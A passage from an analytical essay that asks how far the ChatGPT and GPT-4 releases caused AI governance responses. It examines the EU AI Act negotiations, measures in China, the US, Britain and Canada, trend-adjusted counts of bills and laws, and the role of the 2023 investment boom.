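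In the trilogues that autumn, several governments resisted, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, according to Gstrein and colleagues. France had written the first draft that gave developers of general-purpose AI any responsibilities. A year and a half later, after lobbying by developers at home, it wanted to keep binding rules on their models to a minimum. The success of ChatGPT seems to have made Parliament keener on regulation but some governments more anxious to have AI companies of their own. A single figure for the releases' effect on European regulation would hide both reactions by adding them together.

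On 28 November 2023 the Spanish presidency sent the ambassadors a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It would require all developers of general-purpose models to evaluate and document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise them, and codes of practice would fill in the details. The draft kept the old Czech mechanism, in which implementing acts would adapt the requirements, only for general-purpose systems that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose.

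The draft used two thresholds to decide which models posed a systemic risk. One was $10^{26}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) during training, and the other was 10,000 registered business users in the EU. President Biden's executive order, four weeks earlier, had used the same figure of $10^{26}$ for its reporting rules. The Spanish note doesn't give a source for the number, but it was probably borrowed from the order, which would make this part of the European response partly a response to the American one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the final Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, so the negotiators lowered the limit by a factor of ten after the ambassadors had received the draft.

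The institutions reached a political agreement on 8 December, after 36 hours of negotiation according to Gstrein and colleagues. The agreement kept the two tiers and gave lighter duties to developers who release their models openly, unless the models pose a systemic risk.

ChatGPT cannot have caused the AI Act itself, its division of uses by risk, or the principle that developers of general-purpose AI should have obligations, because all three were already being drafted before its release. Duties that apply to models regardless of their use, the systemic-risk tier, and the AI Office's role in supervising these models all came in 2023. The ChatGPT and GPT-4 releases are a plausible cause of these later additions, but timing alone can't establish that.

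### Two readings of what ChatGPT changed

Uuk argues that people had already known about the gap in the Act since 2021, and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". On this reading, the law-making process worked as it should. Groups outside government identified the problem, the Council began to deal with it, and the releases made it urgent enough to deal with properly.

*Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay in Silicon Continent, a newsletter about European economic policy, argues that lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models to a text they had designed for a world without generative AI, instead of starting a separate and more careful process. The essay relies on an interview that Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission proposal's main author, gave to a Swiss newspaper in September 2025. Mazzini recalls "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" after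 ChatGPT appeared. The mandates of the Commission and Parliament were due to expire in spring 2024, and everyone wanted to show voters a finished law.

Neither Uuk nor Mazzini is neutral, since Uuk's organisation campaigned for the rules and Mazzini had drafted the use-based law that the rules changed. But despite their difference in tone, they can both be right, because Uuk describes when people noticed the problem and Mazzini describes how they wrote the solution. By the start of 2023, EU lawmakers had had about a year and a half's notice that general-purpose AI didn't fit the Act. They then designed the regime for models in less than a year, and the compute threshold was still changing in the last days.

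The Council's text of late 2022 already had a whole title on general-purpose systems and mentioned generative ones, so the critics are wrong that the law was written for a world without generative AI. Silicon Continent also concedes that the releases can't explain many of the provisions it dislikes, such as the high-risk rules for AI in education and the large number of national authorities, which predate them. The timetable fits Mazzini's memory of haste well. The final deadline didn't change, Parliament voted late, and the negotiators had to write a new regime in the time left. The releases could have made the drafting more rushed without making the law arrive any sooner.

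The two readings differ most on what would have happened without ChatGPT. Uuk's account implies that the rules on models would have come eventually, perhaps in weaker form. Mazzini's implies that the EU would have passed something close to the original proposal and dealt with general-purpose AI separately, if at all. The Council's text is the best guide, because it is the last position any of the three institutions adopted without knowing about ChatGPT. If that text had become law, OpenAI could have excluded hiring, credit and every other high-risk purpose in its terms of use. If it did so in good faith and acted against misuse it discovered, it would probably have been exempt from the requirements for general-purpose systems. Parliament might have asked for more even without the releases, so the Council's text gives a low estimate of what the Act would have required. It still suggests that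 the releases made a large difference to what model developers must do.

### China, the United States, Britain and Canada

Other governments also had measures in progress. The table gives the dates of seven that often appear in accounts of the response to ChatGPT.

| Measure | First public step | Final text | Changes after ChatGPT | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: deep synthesis rules | Draft, 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | None | Unaffected |
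| China: generative AI measures | Draft, 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | The whole text is later | New |
| US: chip export controls | Rule, 7 October 2022 | 7 October 2022 | Revision in October 2023 | Unaffected in their original form |
| US: Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Announcement, October 2021 | 4 October 2022 | None | Unaffected |
| US: NIST risk management framework | Law of 1 January 2021 | 26 January 2023 | No change of structure | Unaffected |
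| UK: AI white paper | Policy paper, 18 July 2022 | 29 March 2023 | Passages on foundation models | Altered slightly |
| Canada: Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill, 16 June 2022 | None | Amendments on general-purpose AI | Altered, never passed |

None of the seven is in the "sped up" group. Two governments had set themselves deadlines before the launch, and both missed them. Congress gave NIST, the US standards agency, two years to write the risk framework, until the start of January 2023, and NIST published it a few weeks late. The British government had promised its white paper by the end of 2022 and published it in March 2023. These timetables don't support the idea that the releases mainly brought forward rules that were already coming.

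China's deep synthesis rules are even easier to mistake for a reaction to ChatGPT than the EU Council's position is. They govern services that generate or alter text, images, sound and video, and they explicitly cover question-and-answer dialogue, so they read like rules for chatbots. Three government bodies signed them on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, but published them only on 11 December.

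China's 2023 measures on generative AI are a reasonable candidate for a real reaction to ChatGPT, because no draft of them predates its release. They still depend on older rules. A provider must label generated images and video as the deep synthesis rules require, and must register certain algorithms under rules for recommendation systems that took effect in March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which led the drafting, could move from a first draft to a final text in three months partly because so many of the necessary rules and procedures already existed. The final version was milder than the draft, since it exempted systems that organisations develop but don't offer to the Chinese public.

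Two of the American measures came before ChatGPT, so it did not cause them. The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles, eight weeks before the launch. The Commerce Department issued its controls on exports of advanced chips to China the same week. The department tightened the controls in October 2023, but it had a reason to do so even without the releases, because the original limits had an obvious weakness. In early November 2022, before ChatGPT was public, the chipmaker Nvidia had already announced a chip for China that stayed just below them.

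NIST's AI Risk Management Framework came out eight weeks after ChatGPT, but the agency had published full drafts in March and August 2022, and the final version kept their structure. NIST wrote separate guidance on generative AI in 2024, as Biden's executive order required. That guidance is a better place than the framework to look for an effect of the releases.

A July 2022 policy paper had already set out Britain's approach, in which existing regulators would apply a few common principles to AI in their own fields and the government would not write a new statute for now. The white paper, published two weeks after GPT-4 and on the same day as the pause letter, kept this approach, though it reduced the six principles to five and discussed foundation models. If the releases changed British policy, they did so later that year, when the government turned towards the risks of the most powerful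 models.

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in Parliament in June 2022, before either release, as part of a larger package on privacy. After the releases, it proposed amendments that would have given developers of general-purpose systems duties of their own, much as the European Parliament had done. But the bill was still in committee at the end of 2023, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Canada had a draft ready, a government that wanted to strengthen it, and a public that had seen the same chatbot as everyone else. Under Kingdon's theory, these were good conditions for passing a law. Having a draft in advance may be necessary for a fast response, but Canada's case shows that it is not enough.

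The table leaves out several measures from 2023 that had no earlier draft, including the White House's voluntary commitments, Biden's executive order and the Bletchley declaration. These belong with China's generative AI measures in the "new" group. Presidents, ministers, agencies and companies could agree to all of them without a vote in a legislature. The one major statute on the list, the EU's, had been in draft for 19 months when ChatGPT appeared, and political agreement on it took another year.

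## How big was the jump in political attention once earlier trends are counted?

Dates can show whether a single law was drafted before ChatGPT, but they help less with speeches, opinions and bills about AI, because politicians were already producing these in growing numbers before the releases. The usual way to account for that earlier growth is interrupted time series analysis. An analyst fits a trend to the observations from before the releases, extends it past them, and measures the gap between the extended trend and what happened. The extended trend estimates Y(0), the outcome without the releases.

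### Fitting the trend and reading the gap

The standard regression is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the outcome in period t, and $T_t$ counts periods from the start of the series. $D_t$ is 0 before the break and 1 after it. $P_t$ is 0 before the break and then counts the periods after it, starting at 1. $\beta_0$ is the starting level, and $\beta_1$ is the slope before the break. The level change, $\beta_2$, is the immediate jump. The slope change, $\beta_3$, is how much growth speeds up or slows down afterwards. The error term, $\varepsilon_t$, is the difference between the outcome and the line.

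Suppose a parliament holds 10, 12, 14 and 16 hearings on AI in the four quarters before a release, then 25 and 30 in the next two. Hearings were already rising by 2 a quarter, so the projection is 18 and then 20, and the actual counts are 7 and 10 higher. The level change is the first gap, 7, and the slope change is 3, the amount by which the gap grows in a quarter. Someone who compared 16 with 30 would credit the release with 14 extra hearings in the second quarter instead of 10.

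The slope of a trend can change without a jump in its level. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) applied the regression to the prevalence of em-dashes, which chatbots use heavily, in medical preprints, with the break at ChatGPT's release. The slope was close to zero before the break, and there was no upward jump at the break, but the slope then rose sharply. Prevalence stayed at about 4% for three quarters after the launch, so a comparison of early 2023 with 2022 would have found no effect. It doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025.

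The method can also find spurious breaks. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) tested 175 features of headline language and found that several changed significantly after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher, a model that apparently never had a public web interface. Few journalists can have been using those models to write headlines. Researchers guard against spurious breaks with a placebo test, running the same regression at dates when nothing relevant happened and checking that no break appears.

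For governments, the main difficulty is a lack of data. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of a forum for people with AI companions, had daily observations from before and after the release of GPT-5, but counts of bills and laws are mostly yearly. A series that runs from 2015 to 2023 has eight points before ChatGPT and only one after it, so an analyst can't estimate a change in slope. The analyst can only measure how far 2023 departs from the earlier trend, and the result depends heavily on how that trend is drawn.

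### What politicians said and thought

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of speeches. It uses automated language processing and reading by hand to analyse transcripts from 2014 to 2024 from the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Talk about AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. American speakers stressed defence, Singaporean speakers stressed innovation and the workforce, and speakers in the European Parliament stressed ethical governance. Swiss speakers said little about AI and mostly talked about regulation.

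Any one country's timetable can't easily explain a surge in four legislatures with different electoral calendars. But some of the surge would have happened without the releases, because the European Parliament's long-planned votes on the AI Act were bound to bring debates.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that its narratives about AI hardly changed after ChatGPT, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Throughout the period, members expressed confidence that politics could govern AI and called for coordinated regulation. This is compatible with the surge that Suter and colleagues found, since members can make the same argument more often.

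Most of the figures in this debate come from a yearly index of AI statistics published by the research institute Stanford HAI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 1,247 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 80 countries in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74%. The 2023 count was almost ten times the 2016 count, which implies that mentions grew by roughly 35% a year before ChatGPT. At that rate, there would have been about 1,680 mentions in 2023, so a little over half of the rise was above the earlier trend.

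Even that may overstate the jump. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) counted 1,323 mentions in 25 countries for 2021, more than the later edition gives for 80 countries in 2022. The two editions may have counted differently, but if mentions did fall in 2022, measuring from that low point makes the rise in 2023 look larger.

American politicians were already following public interest in AI before the releases. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million tweets about AI from the public with 1,477 from members of Congress, all posted from 2017 to 2019. When the public tweeted more about AI, members of Congress later did too. This held for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for ethics. Schiff warns that this pattern is only weak evidence of causation. If the link is causal, a burst of public interest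 in 2023 would have drawn Congress's attention in the same way that earlier increases did.

Trends in politicians' opinions are harder to establish because politicians are rarely surveyed. Hatz and colleagues found that support for regulation among local US officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, an increase too large to be sampling error. They had 524 respondents in the first year and 504 in the second, and for simple random samples of that size the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 12 to 24 points. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%, so the gap between the parties halved. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, and the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

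The two waves used separate samples, so the survey can't show how any one person's view changed. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans, which if anything makes the rise look a little smaller. A bigger weakness is that two waves can't show whether support had been climbing for years or was flat until November 2022. The paper dates the first wave to April and May 2022 in its summary but to May and June in the main text, though both are well before ChatGPT's release. The second wave ran in May and June 2023, around the time of Altman's Senate testimony and the statement on extinction, so it may have measured concern near a peak.

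### Did AI bills in Congress really double?

Members of Congress introduced 88 bills mentioning AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023. Stanford HAI says the increase was probably a response to the growing capabilities and public awareness of systems such as ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues cite the same two numbers, but these alone don't show how many of the extra 93 bills were above the earlier trend.

The size of the jump depends on how much the number of bills in Congress would have grown anyway. If it had been growing by 20% a year, we would expect about 106 bills in 2023, 75 fewer than the actual number. The difference falls to 49 if growth had been 50% a year, and to 5 if it had been 100%.

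Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists 1 bill in 2015, 134 in 2021 and 88 in 2022. Average growth from 2015 to 2022 was about 90% a year. Taken literally, that rate favours the 100% assumption and makes 2023 almost an ordinary year. But growth measured from a single bill is a poor guide to 2023, because the number of bills can't keep doubling for long.

The fall in 2022 matters more than the long-run average. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that hasn't passed by the end expires. Sponsors who still want it must introduce it again in the next Congress, where it counts as new. They have less reason to introduce bills in the second year, since their bills from the first are still pending. The 118th Congress opened on 3 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the number of new AI bills would have jumped from 2022 to 2023 even if interest in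 AI had not changed. The fairer baseline is 2021, the first year of the previous Congress.

| Assumed growth per year | Excess in 2023, starting from 88 bills in 2022 | Excess in 2023, starting from 134 bills in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 47 |
| 20% | 75 | −12 |
| 50% | 49 | −121 |
| 100% | 5 | −355 |

The number of bills rose 35% from 2021 to 2023, or about 16% a year. If underlying growth was faster than that, the 2023 count was not above the trend.

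Interest in Congress was already high by then. Omaar's *U.S. AI Policy Report Card* (July 2022) described American policy discourse on AI as "at an all-time high". But congressional interest was growing more slowly than before. The 2022 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index counted 17 mentions of AI in congressional documents in the Congress of 2015–16, 149 in the next, 506 in the one after that, and 295 halfway through the following one. Doubling the last figure gives 590 for the full Congress, 17% more than in the previous one. If the number of bills had grown from 134 at that rate, it would have reached about 156 in 2023, some 25 fewer than first reported. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) later revised the 2023 count to 171, which reduces the excess to 15. Both estimates are rough because they apply the growth rate of mentions to bills, but both are far below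 93.

Members introduced 221 AI bills in 2024, compared with 88 in the second year of the previous Congress. The two-year total rose by 77%, from 222 to 392, and mentions of AI in committee reports rose by 84% between the same two Congresses. Both of these two-year comparisons remove the calendar effect, and both increases are well above the 17% pace. Most of the growth in bills came more than a year after ChatGPT's launch, so the series looks more like a steeper trend than a jump.

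Some of the growth may also come from relabeling, since a count of bills containing the words "artificial intelligence" rises when a sponsor rewrites a privacy proposal as an AI proposal. In Tech Policy Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress AI Policy Edition*, a former congressional staff member recalls that Congress already had dozens of proposals relevant to generative AI, including landmark bills from 2021 and 2022. In 2023 lawmakers "started from scratch" on AI, while bills on privacy, competition and social media had trouble getting attention.

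The number of AI bills depends heavily on the definition used. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Heonuk Ha describes a data set of 204 AI bills in Congress from 2021 to 2024, which he selected by what the bills would do. Stanford HAI's keyword counts for the same years total about 614.

### The state legislatures

State legislators introduced 61 AI bills in 2022 and 150 in 2023, by Stanford HAI's count. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff count a little over 150 from 2019 to 2022, so 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, roughly matched the previous four years combined.

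Comparing 2023 with the previous four years combined makes the jump look larger than it was, because state bills were already increasing quickly. They rose from 5 in 2015 to about 61 in 2022, or by some 43% a year. A series that grows at that rate and ends at 61 totals about 155 over its last four years and would reach 87 the year after. The trend alone would therefore have given 2023 more than half of the earlier four-year total. The actual count was about 63 bills above the trend, which is still large and makes up 70% of the increase from 2022.

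Other counts of state bills give different sizes for the jump:

- Hatz and colleagues cite 191 bills in 2023 and an increase of 440%, which implies only about 35 in 2022.
- The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that his team had found 181 bills for 2018 to 2022.
- A broader search by Bloomberg Government, which included terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithmic bias", had already found 131 bills in 2021, as Stanford HAI reported in 2022.

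Only counts that use the same definition throughout can show a trend. Comparing Bloomberg's 131 with Stanford HAI's 150 would suggest almost no growth, while the figures in Hatz and colleagues would suggest a fivefold rise.

The legislative calendar is a weaker explanation for the states than for Congress. The legislatures of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd years, so more legislators were at work in 2023 than in 2022. But these four states together passed at most four of the 38 state AI laws that Stanford HAI counted in 2023. State AI bills also quadrupled in 2024, when they should have fallen if odd years explained the rise. The tracking service MultiState.ai counted about 150 bills in 2023 (*AI Legislation, By The Numbers*), then 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025 (*2025 State of State AI Policy*).

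As in Congress, most of the growth in the states came after 2023. By then the states had reasons to act that did not depend on the ChatGPT and GPT-4 releases, such as election deepfakes and laws passed in other states, so we can't credit the whole rise to those releases.

### From speeches to binding duties

A government's response can mean at least four things: politicians talk about AI, they introduce bills, they pass laws, or someone acquires a new duty. The rise above the earlier trend gets smaller at each step. The table uses Stanford HAI's figures, and its last column adjusts for either the earlier trend or the calendar.

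| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | Fairer baseline for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in 80 countries' legislatures | 1,247 | 2,175 | About 1,680 on trend |
| State AI bills | 61 | 150 | About 87 on trend |
| Federal AI bills | 88 | 181 | 134 in 2021; about 156 with slow growth |
| State AI laws | 21 | 38 | About 32 on trend |
| Federal AI laws | 9 | 1 | 3 in 2021 |
| AI laws in 128 countries | 39 | 28 | See below |

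The number of state AI laws passed per year rose from 21 to 38 in 2023, but it had been growing since 2015, when there was one, and that trend would have led to about 32 anyway. The excess was therefore about six laws. There was no excess at the federal level, where Congress passed one law mentioning AI in 2023, down from nine the year before. Part of that fall is due to timing, because bills tend to pass late in a two-year Congress, but three had passed in 2021, which was also the first year of a Congress.

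The number of AI laws passed worldwide fell by 11 in the first year after ChatGPT's release. The United States accounted for eight of that drop, so the number elsewhere fell by only three. New national AI strategies had peaked in 2019, when 24 governments published one. Only eight did so in 2023, partly because many countries already had one.

Most of these laws had little to do with governing AI. Of the 28 that countries passed in 2023, Stanford HAI rated two as highly relevant to AI, meaning that AI was their main subject. A budget law that mentions AI training for workers also counts as an AI law. MultiState.ai describes the 2023 bills in American states as mostly "study bills", which set up a committee or request a report. Three quarters of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed in 2023 wanted regulation, but a majority across the survey's two waves thought their own government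 was unlikely to have to decide anything about AI in the next few years.

Binding rules on AI already existed before the releases. Jacobson and colleagues found 19 possible cases of AI legislation that states enacted from 2019 to 2022, and studied regulatory laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois in detail. They also surveyed 129 state legislators shortly before ChatGPT's release and found broad support in both parties for AI policy, although only about 2% of those invited took part.

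Counts of statutes leave out executive action, so they are not enough to conclude that the releases produced only talk. Executive action created most of the new duties in 2023, including those in China's measures on generative AI and the reporting rules in President Biden's order. US federal agencies also issued 25 regulations mentioning AI that year, up from 16 the year before, though only four of the 25 dealt mainly with AI.

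The second is that laws take time. Stanford HAI later counted 131 state AI laws in 2024, up from 49 in 2023, a figure it had revised upwards. It also counted 59 federal AI regulations in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. Congress passed only four AI laws in 2024, compared with nine in the second year of the previous Congress. State lawmaking has since levelled off. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that federal policy shifted towards deregulation.

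Ending the analysis in December 2023 misses laws that the releases helped to cause. Extending it to 2025 catches more of them, but by then elections, newer models and a great deal of money had also changed the politics of AI, so the trend from before ChatGPT is a poor guide to what would have happened without it.

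## What part did the investment boom play?

On 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft announced that it would invest several billion dollars in OpenAI. By the end of the year, investors had put about $25 billion into generative AI. Governments could have been reacting to the money as well as to the chatbot. Whether an analyst should subtract the money's influence depends on how much of the investment ChatGPT had attracted.

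### A boom inside a slump

Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was investing $10 billion in OpenAI, after investing $1 billion in 2019 and a further sum in 2021. Neither company confirmed the $10 billion figure. Microsoft (2023) called the investment "multiyear, multibillion dollar", and OpenAI (2023) used nearly the same words. Microsoft first disclosed a sum in a 2024 regulatory filing, which put its total commitments at $13 billion, according to GeekWire.

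Estimates of the wider boom all show growth, but they differ on how much. Stanford HAI found that private investment in generative AI grew almost ninefold in 2023. *Generative AI VC Trends* (Burke, 2023), a note for the data firm PitchBook, reported that investment by mid-October was 250% higher than in all of 2022. The Hill (2023), also using PitchBook data, put the worldwide total for 2023 at $51.9 billion, more than twice Burke's total.

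Total investment in AI was falling at the same time. The table also includes a broader count from PitchBook's *Q4 2023 Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Report Preview*.

| Investment, in billions of dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private AI investment (Stanford HAI) | 132.4 | 103.4 | 96.0 |
| All AI venture deals (PitchBook) | 143.0 | 96.6 | 90.9 |
| Generative AI (Stanford HAI) | – | about 2.8 | 25.2 |
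| Generative AI (Burke) | about 10 | 6.6 | 23.2 by 15 October |

Stanford HAI later revised its totals for all AI investment upwards, but they still fell by about 28% from 2021 to 2023. Its original figures imply that investment outside generative AI dropped from about $100 billion in 2022 to $71 billion in 2023.

The growth in generative AI investment was also concentrated in a few deals. About two thirds of Burke's 2023 total came from Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Inflection AI and Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Burke separated these from ordinary venture capital because the investors provided much of the value as cloud computing over several years. Ordinary venture rounds brought in only $7.9 billion by mid-October, a pace of about $10 billion a year, roughly the same as in 2021.

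These figures leave out a lot of spending. According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025), Stanford HAI's series covers only outside investment in private companies, so it excludes what Microsoft or Google spent on their own research and data centres. A single large deal can also cause a spike in the series.

Some of the missing spending appears in the accounts of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models. On 24 May 2023, NVIDIA (2023) forecast revenue of $11 billion for the next quarter, 53% more than the $7.19 billion it had just reported. Its shares rose more than 23% in after-hours trading, according to CRN's *Nvidia Stock Surges As Generative AI Frenzy Boosts Sales*. Yet the revenue it had just reported was 13% lower than a year earlier. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* attributes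 record data-centre sales to generative AI, and a 38% fall in gaming sales partly to the economic slowdown.

### Confounder or mediator?

Let R stand for the releases and Y for the governance response. Let $M_0$ be money that investors had already committed before ChatGPT's launch, and $M_1$ the money that the releases attracted. An arrow means that one thing helps to cause another:

$$M_0 \rightarrow R \rightarrow M_1 \rightarrow Y, \qquad M_0 \rightarrow Y, \qquad R \rightarrow Y.$$

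The earlier money, $M_0$, is a confounder. Microsoft's funding and computers helped OpenAI build its models, and the same money could have influenced governments even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The later money, $M_1$, is a mediator.

Suppose a parliament holds 10 more hearings on AI than the year before, of which 2 are due to the earlier money ($M_0$), 3 to the later money, and 5 to the chatbot's direct impression on members. The releases caused the last two groups, or 8 hearings. An analyst who ignores money would credit the releases with all 10, while one who adjusts for all AI investment would credit them with only 5. The analyst should adjust for $M_0$ alone, but investment statistics don't record why investors invested.

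The January 2023 deal belongs partly in both categories. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) appeared on 21 October, almost six weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Fortune (2023) reported on 10 January that the companies had been discussing the deal for months, and that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing it. The launch can't have started the negotiations, but it may have increased the sum, which was unclear in October. If Burke counted the deal at the reported $10 billion, it made up about 43% of the generative AI money in that total.

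Much of the other money looks like a response to the launch. For example, the German developer Aleph Alpha raised just over $30 million between its founding in 2019 and ChatGPT's release, then announced a $500 million round in 2023 (S&P Global, 2024).

*It's been a tough year to raise VC—unless you're an AI startup* (Dowd, 2023) examined companies that use the financial software firm Carta. In the first quarter of 2023, AI companies raised 58% more than in the previous quarter in Series A rounds, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. Other companies raised 54% less, and AI's share of the total rose from 10% to 27%. Most of that rise came from the drop in other companies' funding. If their funding had held steady, AI's share would have reached only about 14%.

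Early-stage funding was also a small part of the market. CB Insights' *State of AI* (2023) counted $5.4 billion of AI funding worldwide in the same quarter, down 43% and the lowest since early 2018. The total evidently left out Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which alone was larger.

Total AI investment is a poor explanation for the growth in political attention in 2023, because it fell while legislators talked about AI more. If investment was a confounder, it must have been investment in a few developers of large models, and some of that came because of ChatGPT.

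### How could money have moved governments?

Investment could have made governments afraid of falling behind. In 2023, generative AI companies in the United States attracted $22.5 billion of private investment, compared with $0.7 billion in the EU and Britain together, according to Stanford HAI. This fear could explain why France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on general-purpose models that autumn. France had proposed duties for developers in May 2022, a year before the French company Mistral AI was founded. Mistral raised more than $100 million in June 2023, when it was four weeks old, as Dowd notes. Negotiating papers that cite the funding gap, or a change of position soon after a funding round like Mistral's, would be evidence for this explanation. If it is right, the boom weakened the European rules, even if it also made politicians pay more attention to AI.

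Richer companies can also pay for more lobbying, which might explain why the White House settled for voluntary commitments in July 2023. Lobbying records would support this only if they showed that the companies' spending rose after they raised money and before officials chose voluntary commitments. Six of the seven companies that signed had invested or raised money in the year's large AI deals, but they were also among the leading developers, so officials would probably have invited them anyway.

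The stock market may have drawn politicians' attention too. Almost 80% of Fortune 500 earnings calls mentioned AI in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Market excitement would explain an increase in speeches and hearings better than it would explain the content of any rule. A researcher could check whether legislators mentioned AI more often after large market moves that didn't coincide with a new model. Nvidia's May forecast is a good case to test, though it can't have caused the Senate hearing with Altman, which took place eight days earlier, or Italy's order against ChatGPT, which came almost two months earlier.

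Demand for chips could have made hardware seem more important to national security. That might explain why the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, and why President Biden's executive order required companies to report large computing clusters. Official documents that cite rising orders or shortages would be evidence for this. The export controls are the weaker example, because the gap in the original limits was reason enough to tighten them. In November 2023, NVIDIA (2023) quoted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that nations were investing in AI clouds to serve local demand, so by then some governments were customers as well as regulators.

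A future shock would hit a much larger industry. According to Stanford HAI, private AI investment reached $344.7 billion in 2025, more than three times the 2023 figure in the same revised series, and large cloud companies had also sharply increased their capital spending.

### Interest rates and layoffs

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. Venture funding for startups of all kinds fell from $655 billion in 2021 to $224 billion by 8 December 2023, according to GlobalData figures cited by IT-Online (2023), which attributed the fall to rising rates and fears of recession. AI companies stood out more because little else was attracting money. One startup founder told Dowd that investors didn't even want to meet companies whose products did not use generative AI.

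Rising interest rates can also hide some of ChatGPT's effect on investment. Ordinary venture funding for generative AI only kept pace with 2021, but if it had shrunk as much as the rest of the market, it would have been on course for about $3.5 billion in 2023 instead of $10 billion. This estimate assumes that generative AI would have followed the market without ChatGPT, which is doubtful because Burke found that image generators such as Stable Diffusion had already brought a surge of deals in 2022.

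Technology companies were also cutting jobs. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft announced 10,000 on 18 January 2023, five days before its OpenAI investment, and Google's parent company announced 12,000 two days after Microsoft. The companies had reasons unrelated to chatbots for cutting costs, but news of layoffs may have made the public and legislators more worried about AI and work.

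The survey by Hatz and colleagues can't separate these influences, because the largest layoffs, most of the interest-rate rises and both releases fell between its two waves. Researchers could try to separate them by comparing officials from places with many technology jobs to officials from places with few. If layoffs mattered, support for AI regulation should have risen more where companies had cut the most jobs.

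### Why studies of firms and workers don't transfer

Economists who study ChatGPT's effect on firms and workers face the same concurrent shocks. Their usual solution is difference-in-differences, with more and less exposed people or companies in place of the dark and lit towns. In simplified form, they estimate

$$Y_{it} = \mu_i + \delta_t + \beta\,(E_i \times P_t) + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for unit $i$, such as an occupation or a bank, at time $t$. $\mu_i$ captures lasting differences between units, and $\delta_t$ captures whatever affects all of them equally at that time, such as a general slowdown. $E_i$ is the unit's exposure to AI, and $P_t$ is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 after it. $\beta$ is the extra change in the more exposed units, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error term.

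*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) used this approach to study American wages from 2018 to June 2026. It compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter, using an index that other researchers had built before ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT's release, an extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, that gain shrank by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations.

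Levy Yeyati and colleagues say that a time series alone would not be enough, because the wage advantage of educated workers had already stopped growing. Their comparison assumes that, without ChatGPT, the returns to schooling and experience would have changed in parallel in the two groups. Neither a check for divergence before the release nor a placebo test at the start of the pandemic showed an effect on the return to schooling. Removing the technology sector also changed little, so its layoffs are an unlikely explanation. They can't rule out that the kinds of workers who stayed in exposed jobs changed after the release.

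*The Innovation Tax*, the study of 809 American financial institutions, also uses $\delta_t$ to remove common shocks. It estimates that adopting generative AI reduced banks' return on equity, a measure of profit, by 4.28 percentage points. Interest rates are a particular problem because they affect some banks' profits far more than others, and $\delta_t$ removes only the effect that all banks share. If the banks that adopted AI were also more sensitive to rates, the Federal Reserve's rate changes could have caused some of the estimated effect. The study also finds interference, meaning that when one bank adopts AI, results change at similar banks.

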